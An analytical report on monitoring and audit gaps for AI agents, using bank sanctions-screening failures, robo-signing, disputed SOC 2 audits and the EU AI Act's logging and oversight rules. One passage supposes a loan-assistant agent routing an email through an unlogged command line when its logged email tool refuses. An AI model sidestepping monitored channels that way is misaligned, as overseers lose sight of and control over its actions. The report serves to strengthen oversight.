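British banks may not deal with people under financial sanctions, whose names the government publishes. Starling, a British bank, screened all its customers, but from July 2017 to January 2023 a configuration error limited its software to checking them against sanctioned individuals with UK citizenship or residency. That was 39 of 3,088 names, or 1.3%, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms.

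For the last seven months of that period, the software produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. This could have meant that no customer resembled anyone on the list. Starling kept no count of alerts, so nobody could notice that they had stopped. Starling also had no method for testing the software, when it was installed or later.

In March 2021, the FCA warned Starling that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people with known links to the UK, although its own policy promised much more. The fault remained until after an internal review found it on 30 January 2023. Starling corrected the configuration within two weeks and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. An alert is only a possible match, since many people share a name with someone on the list, but Starling did find that at least one sanctioned person had opened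 an account.

The FCA concluded that Starling had failed to take reasonable care to control its financial-crime risks, and fined it £28,959,426. The fine also covers Starling's breach of a September 2021 agreement to open no new accounts for high-risk customers. Starling opened 54,359 such accounts after agreeing to the restriction, which the engineers who had to change its systems did not know about. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

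### Robo-signing

Between 2010 and 2012, a scandal over American mortgages exposed a different kind of failure, known as robo-signing. Employees at several large companies had been signing affidavits in bulk without looking at the files. Where a lender needs a court's permission to repossess a home, the company that manages the loan files an affidavit, a sworn statement that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain sum. The signer must also swear to have personal knowledge of the facts or to have reviewed the records. The practice came to light when homeowners' lawyers questioned the signers under oath.

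Federal regulators issued orders against 14 mortgage companies in April 2011. In February 2012, the five largest agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

The affidavits made false claims about the checking itself. Their scope was not the problem, since every case that went to court could have its own affidavit. The companies argued that most of the borrowers had stopped paying, but a judge couldn't use the affidavits to tell which ones were still paying.

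Software can truthfully sign a statement such as "This program compared these entries with this rule" even if no person was involved. Signing starts to resemble robo-signing when the statement implies a human review that didn't happen. A compliance officer who approves 500 flagged traces in one click, under a heading such as "human review completed", is doing much the same as the mortgage employees who robo-signed documents.

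### What a clean sample shows when coverage is partial

A simple calculation shows how much a gap in scope can matter. Suppose a company checks 3,000 of an agent's actions, drawn at random from those its checks can reach, and finds no violation. If the true violation rate among such actions is p, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when the violation rate p is about 0.001, and it is lower at any higher rate. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%, but only for the kind of action it sampled.

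Now suppose that the checks can reach only a share c of all the agent's actions. The sample contains no information about the rest, so in the worst case every one of them is a violation. The upper bound on the overall rate is then

c × 0.1% + (1 − c)

| Share of actions within reach | Upper bound on the overall violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 20.1% |
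| 8%, as at TD Bank | 92.0% |

With coverage of 95%, nearly all of the 5.1% bound comes from the actions that nobody could check. Even three million clean results from the same kind of check would lower it only to 5.0%.

A small sample from the uncovered part does far more. If the company draws 300 actions at random from the missing 5% and finds no violation, the rate there is below about 1%, and the overall bound becomes

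0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.15%

The confidence is a little lower, at least 90%, because two separate estimates both have to be correct. The 300 extra checks add little work to the first 3,000, but the company needs a list of the uncovered actions before it can sample them.

A company can't assume that unchecked actions break the rules only as often as checked ones, because people who want to break a rule look for places where nobody enforces it. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest of the three laundering networks, tried numerous institutions and put most of the money through TD Bank because its policies were by far the most permissive. Most of TD Bank's unmonitored payments were surely ordinary wages and bills, and the true rate of violations will usually be well below the worst case, but a company needs evidence about the unchecked actions to show that.

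The value of c also depends on whether one measures coverage by number or by value. TD Bank monitored 8% of its transactions by number but 26% by value. If an agent sends many routine messages and a few large payments, monitoring could cover 99% of its actions and still miss most of the money.

The calculation also assumes that the check detects every violation in the sample. If it detects only a share s, a clean sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.1% divided by s. Starling's software looked for 1.3% of the names, which would raise the bound to about 8%. This figure is rough because it treats all the names as equally likely to appear, although a sanctioned person living in Britain was more likely to want a British bank account. The real share of sanctioned customers was surely tiny, but the screening couldn't establish that.

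### How agents fall outside the scope

An agent may be missing from the company's register. For example, an employee can start a coding agent on a laptop, give it a personal access key and connect it to the customer database. The compliance software still reports that it covers 100% of agents, because it counts only the registered ones. To find the others, the company needs a list that doesn't depend on registration, such as the model providers' invoices or the access keys that its databases have accepted. Checking the register against such a list is equivalent to the venue list and reconciliation that the OCC required of JPMorgan.

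A registered agent may also have tools outside the logged path. Suppose the loan assistant has an email tool that logs every message and a command line that doesn't. It can send an email from the command line with a short script. The unlogged actions probably differ from the logged ones, because the agent has a reason to try the command line when the email tool refuses a message. This gap is separate from the omissions described earlier, in which a harness dropped tool calls from its own record.

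When an agent hands work to other agents, its log can cover less of the work while still including every task. Suppose the loan assistant takes four actions on each application and passes the rest to another company's agent, which takes six. The first agent's log contains every application, so a dashboard that counts tasks would show full coverage. But the log contains only 40% of the actions, so even if a sample from it showed no violations, the overall violation rate could still be as high as about 60%.

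Coverage can also fall as an agent changes. TD Bank launched Zelle in 2017 but did not introduce a monitoring scenario designed for it until February 2023. Companies can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon, so they have many more chances to make the same mistake. They could apply the rule that the OCC set for JPMorgan's trading venues and let an agent use a new tool only after someone has confirmed that the checks cover it.

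Two simple checks would have exposed Starling's error. Starling could have entered a fictitious customer with the name of a sanctioned person who lived abroad and checked whether it triggered an alert. An alarm for a sudden fall in the number of alerts would have caught the seven months without alerts, though not the problem in the five years before them. A company can test its monitoring of agents by planting a known violation in each system it believes the monitoring covers. This won't reveal systems the company has overlooked, so it also needs an independent list of its systems.

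### How far the comparison with banks holds

All three banks had legal duties to monitor, supervisors who examined them, and the risk of large fines. Many companies that run agents have none of these for most of what their agents do, so gaps in agent monitoring will probably last longer, and fewer will become public.

However, supervision did not prevent the gaps in the banks' monitoring. Regulators had criticised TD Bank's monitoring since 2013, and the FCA described Starling's practice of checking only for people with UK links 22 months before the bank corrected it. JPMorgan discovered its gap by accident after seven years. Supervisors contributed more afterwards, when they established how much the banks had missed and published the figures.

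Because banking has reliable totals, investigators could calculate that TD Bank had missed 92% of transactions and that Starling had used 39 of 3,088 names. A bank has to account for every payment, an exchange records every order, and the government publishes the full sanctions list. Few companies have a comparable total for their agents' actions. Without one, they can't calculate c, and a claim of "95% coverage" may leave out systems that nobody listed.

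A company that is only now introducing agents has an advantage over TD Bank, whose monitoring dated from 2008 and by 2021 had technical barriers that made it hard even to add a scenario. The company can route all its agents' model calls and network traffic through a few points it controls, and block anything that tries to bypass them. This is much easier to do at the start than after hundreds of agents are in use.

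The cases also can't show how common such gaps are, because regulators publish orders about failures, not about monitoring that works. But they show that a gap can last for years at banks with compliance departments, internal auditors and regular inspections.

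## Independence: when the seller of evidence shapes the verdict

The TD Bank employees who knew about the unmonitored payments could only propose a fix. An outside auditor has more power, because a company can't publish a clean audit report that the auditor refuses to sign. But an auditor that would lose most of its business by refusing has a reason not to look too closely, and readers learn little from a certificate that every applicant gets.

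### Who does what in a SOC 2 examination

Large customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which contains an accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant.

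The report has up to five parts, according to DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, an anonymous post about a compliance company of that name:

| Part | Who should write it |
|---|---|
| The auditor's opinion | The auditor |
| Management's assertion that the report is accurate | The supplier |
| Description of the system | The supplier |
| List of controls | The supplier, often with a consultant or software vendor |
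| Tests of those controls and their results | The auditor |
| Other information (optional) | The supplier |

The list of controls and the tests usually appear in the same part of the report, so a reader can easily miss that they should have different authors.

KPMG's *Beyond compliance* explains that the report's readers are mainly customers deciding whether to buy and the accountants who audit those customers' finances. Only parties who know enough about the system to understand the report may use it, so most readers see one supplier's report and can't compare it with others by the same auditor.

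Each result involves collecting evidence, testing it and drawing a conclusion. For example, a control may require a company to close departing employees' accounts within a day. Software can collect the departure dates and the closing dates. To test the control, the auditor checks the list of leavers against the payroll, picks a sample of them and compares the dates. If two of forty accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor must decide whether that is a minor exception or a sign that the control doesn't work.

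A vendor can automate evidence collection and much of the comparison without threatening the auditor's independence. But if the vendor also chooses the tests and writes the conclusion, the supplier is in effect paying for its own verdict. The auditor also has to test the software, since a faulty connection can omit half the employees who have left. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024), from Minnesota's society of accountants, notes that a December 2022 alert warned about auditors who rely on such tools without testing them.

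### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that it says can make a company compliant in days. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed Delve's customers to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their draft audit reports. DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of those customers, published an analysis of the drafts in March 2026. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations.

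WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* gives the most repeated figure, that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver's count shows only that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contain the same sentence about security software on staff devices. This is good evidence of a shared template for the system description, but a company can use a template and still describe itself accurately.

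The identical test results are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the controls triggered by a security incident, a significant change in key staff or the loss of a customer, because none of these had happened. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

Suppose each company had a 95% chance of losing no customer during its observation period, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 lost none is then

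0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017

or about one in 590,000. Even if the chance for each company were 99%, all 259 would keep every customer only about 7% of the time. The statement was therefore almost certainly false for some clients, unless someone corrected it before the final report.

DeepDelver also found auditors' opinions and test results in drafts for clients who had not yet supplied a signature or a description of their company. Even drafts made from test entries such as "sdf" included an auditor's report. Another draft had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number. The one report without the shared sentence had its own detailed description, but the same controls and results as the rest. Its stated scope was all five SOC 2 criteria, although the tests covered only security.

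DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform invented evidence, offering customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and marking employees as having completed training and background checks when they had done neither. These claims rest more heavily on DeepDelver's own account and screenshots. The author saw the process up close but also took part in it, and admits that their employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and let false answers go to prospective customers.

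Delve advertised AI agents that would collect evidence and write reports. DeepDelver says the product contained almost no AI and consisted mostly of forms and templates.

### Delve's reply and what reporters confirmed

Delve's *Response to misleading claims* denies that the company issues audit reports, fake or otherwise. Delve says it gives auditors a dashboard of evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the founders also called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve conducted an internal investigation and blamed a malicious actor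 who had posed as a customer.

Some of this can be true without refuting the main allegation, because a vendor can write an auditor's conclusions and have someone else sign them. By Delve's own account, the draft exists before the auditor tests anything, so the dispute is about whether the draft already contained the results and whether the auditors then did any testing.

If the leaked files are genuine, they are strong evidence about whether the drafts contained results. DeepDelver reproduces a December email in which Delve's chief executive told customers that a document with links to "draft audit reports" had been public. The motives of whoever found the document don't affect what the drafts contain.

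It is harder to establish whether the auditors tested anything. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that customers had published and found the same text, apart from a digital signature. An auditor who tested every control and agreed with the draft would also leave its text unchanged, but that explanation is hard to believe for 259 reports with the same unlikely results. The auditors' working papers could show whether they tested the controls.

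The Tech and Inc. confirm several consequences but attribute the central claims to the anonymous post. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it, and Inc. names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the customers that announced moves to rivals. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik conceded that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" and said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, but did not admit that anyone had fabricated evidence. Delve also offered free re-audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP.

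### LiteLLM, the lawsuits and the AICPA

LiteLLM, which makes open-source software for sending requests to language models, suffered a malware attack in March 2026. Its chief technology officer, Ishaan Jaffer, then said the company would re-certify with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find its own independent auditor. Simplify's *Delve Technologies*, a job-board page that appears to repeat news reports, describes this as a break with Delve. That supports reports that LiteLLM had obtained certifications through Delve, but the page doesn't show which ones or who signed them.

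The attack is weak evidence about the quality of those certifications, because a company with good security practices can still suffer such an attack, as the TanStack case showed.

The lawsuits are also easy to misread. The class action that Lisa Gill filed in California on 1 April 2026 is against Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and alleges that Mercor neglected basic security. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes this suit but blames "fraudulent audits" for the data breach at Mercor. WeMoral mentions a class action that followed the Delve allegations but doesn't name a court or a case.

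The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It has promised to act against members who did not follow professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed auditors to the state boards that license accountants. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* (2026), updated in late August, lists guidance from May for reviewers of accountants' work as the latest confirmed step.

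### BF Borgers

Another case of mass-produced audits involved BF Borgers, an accounting firm that audited public companies' financial statements. In May 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), which regulates American securities markets, announced an order covering 369 of the firm's clients and more than 1,500 filings from January 2021 to June 2023. The SEC formally found that at least 75% of those clients' filings included audits or reviews that broke the required standards.

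The order found that staff followed instructions from the owner, Benjamin Borgers, to copy working papers from earlier jobs and change only the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never happened. They also recorded approval by Borgers and by a quality reviewer, a second accountant who must check the work before the firm issues its report. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that at least 1,625 filings had no such review.

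One staff member applied sign-offs in three people's names within seconds to make the audit files look properly reviewed, according to Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024). Software that checked only whether each file had all its sign-offs would have passed these files. Checking the sign-off times could have raised suspicion, since nobody can review an audit in a few seconds.

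Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties and accepted permanent suspension from practising before the SEC. The conduct the order describes didn't require AI, since people can copy a document and change the date. The case also had no software vendor between auditor and client, so removing the vendor doesn't guarantee an honest audit.

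### Why weak audits might survive

Corporate Compliance Insights argues that Delve did not invent the underlying problem but may have industrialised it. The argument about incentives has four premises:

- The company under audit pays the auditor.
- Its customers seldom read the report.
- Companies therefore buy whatever is fastest and cheapest.
- Auditors who skip tests are rarely caught.

If all four are true, careful auditors lose business to careless ones.

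Companies also pay their own auditors in ordinary financial audits, so payment alone can't explain why some audits are worse than others. A software vendor that refers clients to an auditor can put more pressure on it than any single client. If an audit firm has 200 clients who pay equal fees, refusing one of them a clean report risks 0.5% of its income. If 180 of those clients came through one vendor, and that vendor stops sending work to auditors who find problems, the same refusal risks 90%.

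Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns about this kind of dependence. It also describes vendors that set the examination fee, impose deadlines, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client or charge the auditor for access to evidence. Under the AICPA's code, the auditor must set the fee, and must decline or stop the work if the arrangement prevents compliance with professional standards. DeepDelver alleges that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. Even if that is true, how much the firms relied on Delve would depend on how much other work they had.

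The evidence that customers don't read reports is mostly anecdotal. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers never opened the employer's report or looked at its public security page. Others asked for the risk assessment and the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The employer had no such test, and it lost several deals during customers' security reviews. The claim that customers don't read reports therefore seems true of some customers but not all.

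Even a careful customer who read only one report would struggle to notice that 259 reports had the same results. But some faults are visible in a single report. In the leaked drafts, for example, one control was that the company held cyber insurance, and the listed result was that the auditor couldn't test it because there had been no cyber incidents. An auditor could have tested it by asking to see the policy.

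There is better evidence that speed sells. A month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) described dozens of vendors, some of which promised compliance within weeks or even hours. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs an AICPA working group on SOC 2, said mid-sized audit firms face intense pressure on fees. These accountants compete with the networks they criticise, but the vendors' advertising supports their description.

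A low price can also be a warning. DeepDelver's employer paid $6,000 for SOC 2, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour for the specialists. The employer says that instead of the penetration test, it received only an automated scan.

Speed alone isn't a sign of poor work, and the accountants in the article welcome software that collects evidence automatically. But the software cannot shorten the period that a Type II report covers or decide which risks matter to a particular company.

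A customer usually can't tell that an auditor skipped a test. Without a breach, nobody has a reason to ask, and even if there is one, it may have had nothing to do with the missing test. The main safeguard is peer review, in which accountants from another firm examine a sample of the auditing firm's work.

Peer review has gaps. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new audit firm can sell reports before its first review. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) searched 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 work, but many of their ratings were undisclosed. Among all enrolled firms, 3.6% failed, which could mean that most firms do good work or that reviewers are lenient. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a competitor of Delve. Probo, another vendor, claims in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies*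 (2026) that no audit firm has faced meaningful discipline for empty SOC 2 reports.

The AICPA has since acknowledged one of the weaknesses. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) says that a reviewer who looks at only one SOC 2 file will often miss the problem. Where the risk is high, reviewers should now compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor didn't tailor the work to each client, the examinations fail the standard.

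Comparing five reports would very likely have exposed the 259 matching sets of results, if the final reports were the same as the drafts. This would work less well against a vendor that used a language model to reword each report. Reviewers would then have to pick a few results and ask for the evidence behind them. That takes longer, but the evidence is much harder to fake convincingly.

### Reputation, liability and separate roles

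The damage to Delve's reputation drove away customers and a prominent investor within weeks of the post. But this happened only after a spreadsheet became public by mistake and someone spent months analysing it. A small audit firm that few customers have heard of has much less reputation to lose than an established one, which has a name to protect even when nobody is checking its work.

Legal liability is also a deterrent, as the end of BF Borgers shows. Signing SOC 2 reports without a licence breaks state law, and Linton says an accountant who endorses a vendor's false promises can be liable for them. A customer harmed by a bad report may not be able to recover its losses from the auditor, because the customer would probably have to show that a proper test would have prevented the harm. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may instead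 fall on the companies that relied on the certifications.

These safeguards weaken the incentive argument. The argument explains how poor reports could survive, but it doesn't show that they are common. Pawlicki says most service organisations hire credible auditors, which is plausible, but she speaks for the profession and gives no figures.

The most practical reply is to automate evidence collection but give the vendor no part in the auditor's decisions. The company would hire and pay the auditor separately, as LiteLLM said it would. The vendor's draft would leave the test results and the opinion blank. The auditor would choose the samples and have access to the original systems as well as the dashboard. FedRAMP, the US government's cloud programme, similarly has the provider and the assessor keep separate records.

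At the bank, the compliance software could flag which of the loan assistant's emails appear to lack approval. An auditor whom the bank chose without the vendor's help would repeat some of the checks and decide whether the exceptions matter. This costs more than accepting the software's results, and the bank may resent paying to repeat checks that have already passed. But an auditor who only reads the dashboard won't catch anything the software missed.

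## What AI laws require to be recorded, and who judges compliance

EU law seldom requires a bank to have an independent auditor check its loan assistant. Under the EU AI Act, the company that builds such an assistant decides for itself whether the assistant meets the Act's requirements. The company also has to work out which events the log must contain, because the Act lists them for only one other kind of system.

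### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act classifies AI systems by what people use them for, so two agents with the same architecture can be subject to very different duties. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

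A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product.

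The bank's assistant falls under Annex III if it evaluates whether individuals are creditworthy. Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on it must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a loan assistant is unlikely to qualify.

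Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds an assistant for its own use is both provider and deployer.

A company can also become a provider without writing any code. If an employer sets up a general office agent to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the agent high-risk and the employer its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the original provider will have to give the employer documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. Sellers have a reason to include this restriction in their terms, and the employer would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

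### The amended dates

The EU's high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Many papers from early 2026, including *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) and one by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, give the original Act's start date of August 2026. The EU changed that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, nine days before the rules were due to start.

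According to the regulation, the delay occurred because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The regulation did not change the articles on logging, human oversight or log retention. A compliance tool built for August 2026 may therefore have the right content, but a report it produces today can't show that a company has met a duty already in force.

Some agents will stay outside the rules even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111, as published on EUR-Lex, a system in service before its date has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new prompt, model or tool is a significant change to an agent's design. A bank that relied on this exemption would need a record of the design on 2 December 2027 and of every later change.

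### What the log must contain and how long to keep it

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
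- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- letting the deployer monitor its operation

Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database, have a set list of what to record. They must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, such as a loan assistant, the provider has to decide which events are relevant.

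Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or a second writer. A log that the harness writes about itself can satisfy the article, but Zhao and colleagues showed that such a log may leave a particular claim undecidable.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate. Article 26(6), which the British law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Article 26* page, places a matching duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A bank would have trouble arguing that six months suits a system used for loan decisions, since an applicant may complain a year after a refusal.

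Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If the loan assistant passes part of its work to another company's agent, the bank may have no duty to keep that agent's log. However, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services about the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider could use that agreement to secure a supplier's records.

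### What an "Article 12" label can mean

Traccia and similar tools attach article numbers to log entries. For example, when the loan assistant looks up an applicant's credit history, the tool might label the entry "Article 12".

The label can truthfully mean that the system recorded the event automatically and that somebody judged this kind of event relevant to one of the three purposes. That judgment is a legal opinion, though a reasonable one here, since a deployer monitoring a loan assistant would want to know which data it consulted.

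The label can't mean that the assistant complies with Article 12. The article concerns what a system can record, and one entry shows only that it can record one kind of event. A system might log every credit lookup for a year and still have no way to record that an engineer replaced the language model. That change could well be a substantial modification, so the log would not serve the first purpose on the list.

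To support a claim about the whole system, the provider could list the kinds of event it considers relevant, give a reason for each, and test them one at a time. An engineer would swap the model, remove a tool, trigger an error and override a recommendation in a test copy of the assistant, then check that each event appears in the log. The resulting short test report would be more useful for this purpose than thousands of labelled entries.

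Article 12 concerns what a system is able to log. Read literally, it is arguably met by a system that can log everything, even if the deployer keeps only one trace in ten. The deployer might then breach its own duties to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. A label that names only Article 12 does not distinguish the logging the provider built from the logging the deployer switched on.

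### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. The strictest rule is again for remote biometric identification, where in most cases at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A loan assistant could comply with fewer approvals if its overseers can intervene in practice.

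Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of this oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, the escalation route, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

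Compliance tools usually label approvals as evidence for Article 14. An approval shows that somebody used a review screen, but not that they could have stopped the assistant. That ability matters more for an agent than for a scoring model, because an agent may send an email before anyone has read its plan. Better evidence would come from a drill in which a reviewer tries to halt the assistant mid-task and the company records how many more actions it takes before stopping.

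### Who assesses whom

The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into service. The Act defines this as the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. This can be a notified body, which is an organisation (often a private testing company) that a national authority has designated to assess products.

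| System | Example | Rules apply from | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Annex III, biometrics | An agent that identifies people in video | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I products | A clinical agent that counts as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body |
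| Not high-risk | An agent that summarises meetings | No assessment | Nobody |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page reproduces the rule for the first row, under which providers use "internal control" without a notified body. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and appliances. The marking on a loan assistant therefore rests on the provider's own declaration, though a customer might assume that an outside laboratory tested the product.

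Where a notified body is involved, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to supervise the quality system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April that AI in an Annex I product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. The July regulation clarifies that high-risk status doesn't always require the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards assess their own compliance, they can still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

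The regulation also introduced codes for the kinds of AI that each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers generative systems, including those that use general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI", a term the regulation doesn't define. Most current agents run on general-purpose models and seem to fit both codes, so a provider may have to ask which code its notified body needs.

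After release, public authorities judge compliance. The national authority that supervises a bank normally also judges the bank's assistant. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible when the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system, with exceptions including banks, critical infrastructure and Annex I products. The AI Office would therefore supervise a recruitment agent that a large AI developer built on its own model.

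The AI Office can order a company to retain data and give it access to a system, and it can enter business premises. It can also fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If a company answers a request for the full record with a compliance file that omits a tenth of the agent's actions, submitting that file could itself be an offence.

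National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation in a machine-readable format through the supervising authority. An equality body that suspected a loan assistant of age discrimination could use this power to recalculate the rates for each age group itself.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to turn them into specifications that engineers can follow. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that applies it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still show that the system breaks the law. A provider may use its own solution instead of the standards, but must justify it.

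Three standards matter most for agent logs. Nannini and colleagues described their status in early 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management systems (Article 17) | Public consultation finished in January |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Working draft, not yet open to public consultation |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of AI systems, in support of prEN 18229-1 | Draft |

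The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. In July, the EU's legislators still gave late standards as a reason to postpone the rules. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it, as Cilla Ugarte and colleagues point out about prEN 18286.

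A vendor that advertises "conformity with prEN 18229-1" based on the working draft therefore claims very little. The committee could still change the draft, and its confidentiality rules kept customers from checking the product against the text. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier, gives no presumption of conformity either. Nannini and colleagues argue that it can't replace prEN 18286, partly because the two standards address risks to different things.

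The standards also depend on one another. The quality management standard requires a provider to identify every requirement that applies to its system and choose a way to meet each one. A provider that follows only the logging standard still has to meet the requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. An agent's behaviour drifts when it changes during use, perhaps because the agent accumulates memories or a supplier updates the model behind it.

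The Act's definitions support much of this conclusion. A conformity assessment applies to a system as the provider has described it. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the definition of a substantial modification, which is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in that assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. VDE, a German technical association, notes an exception for changes that the provider determined and documented in advance. A provider that can't trace how its agent has changed can't tell whether the changes stayed within those documented limits, so it can't show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed.

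The argument depends on the word "untraceable", because under the Act, some systems are expected to adapt after release. Suppose the bank runs the same 500 test applications through its assistant every week. At the assessment, the assistant recommended approving 310 of them (62%). Three months later it recommends approving 275 (55%), and the log shows that the model supplier released a new version the week before. The bank has now traced the drift to a likely cause. If it set a limit of three percentage points in advance, it also knows that the drift is outside the planned range and that it needs to consider a new assessment.

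A shift in behaviour doesn't always mean the system has changed. The assistant may approve fewer people because poorer people have started to apply, even though the software is the same. Fixed test cases help distinguish changes in the system from changes in the applicants, because the test applicants stay the same. But they would miss drift in situations the tests don't cover, which is a serious weakness for an agent that can choose among many tools.

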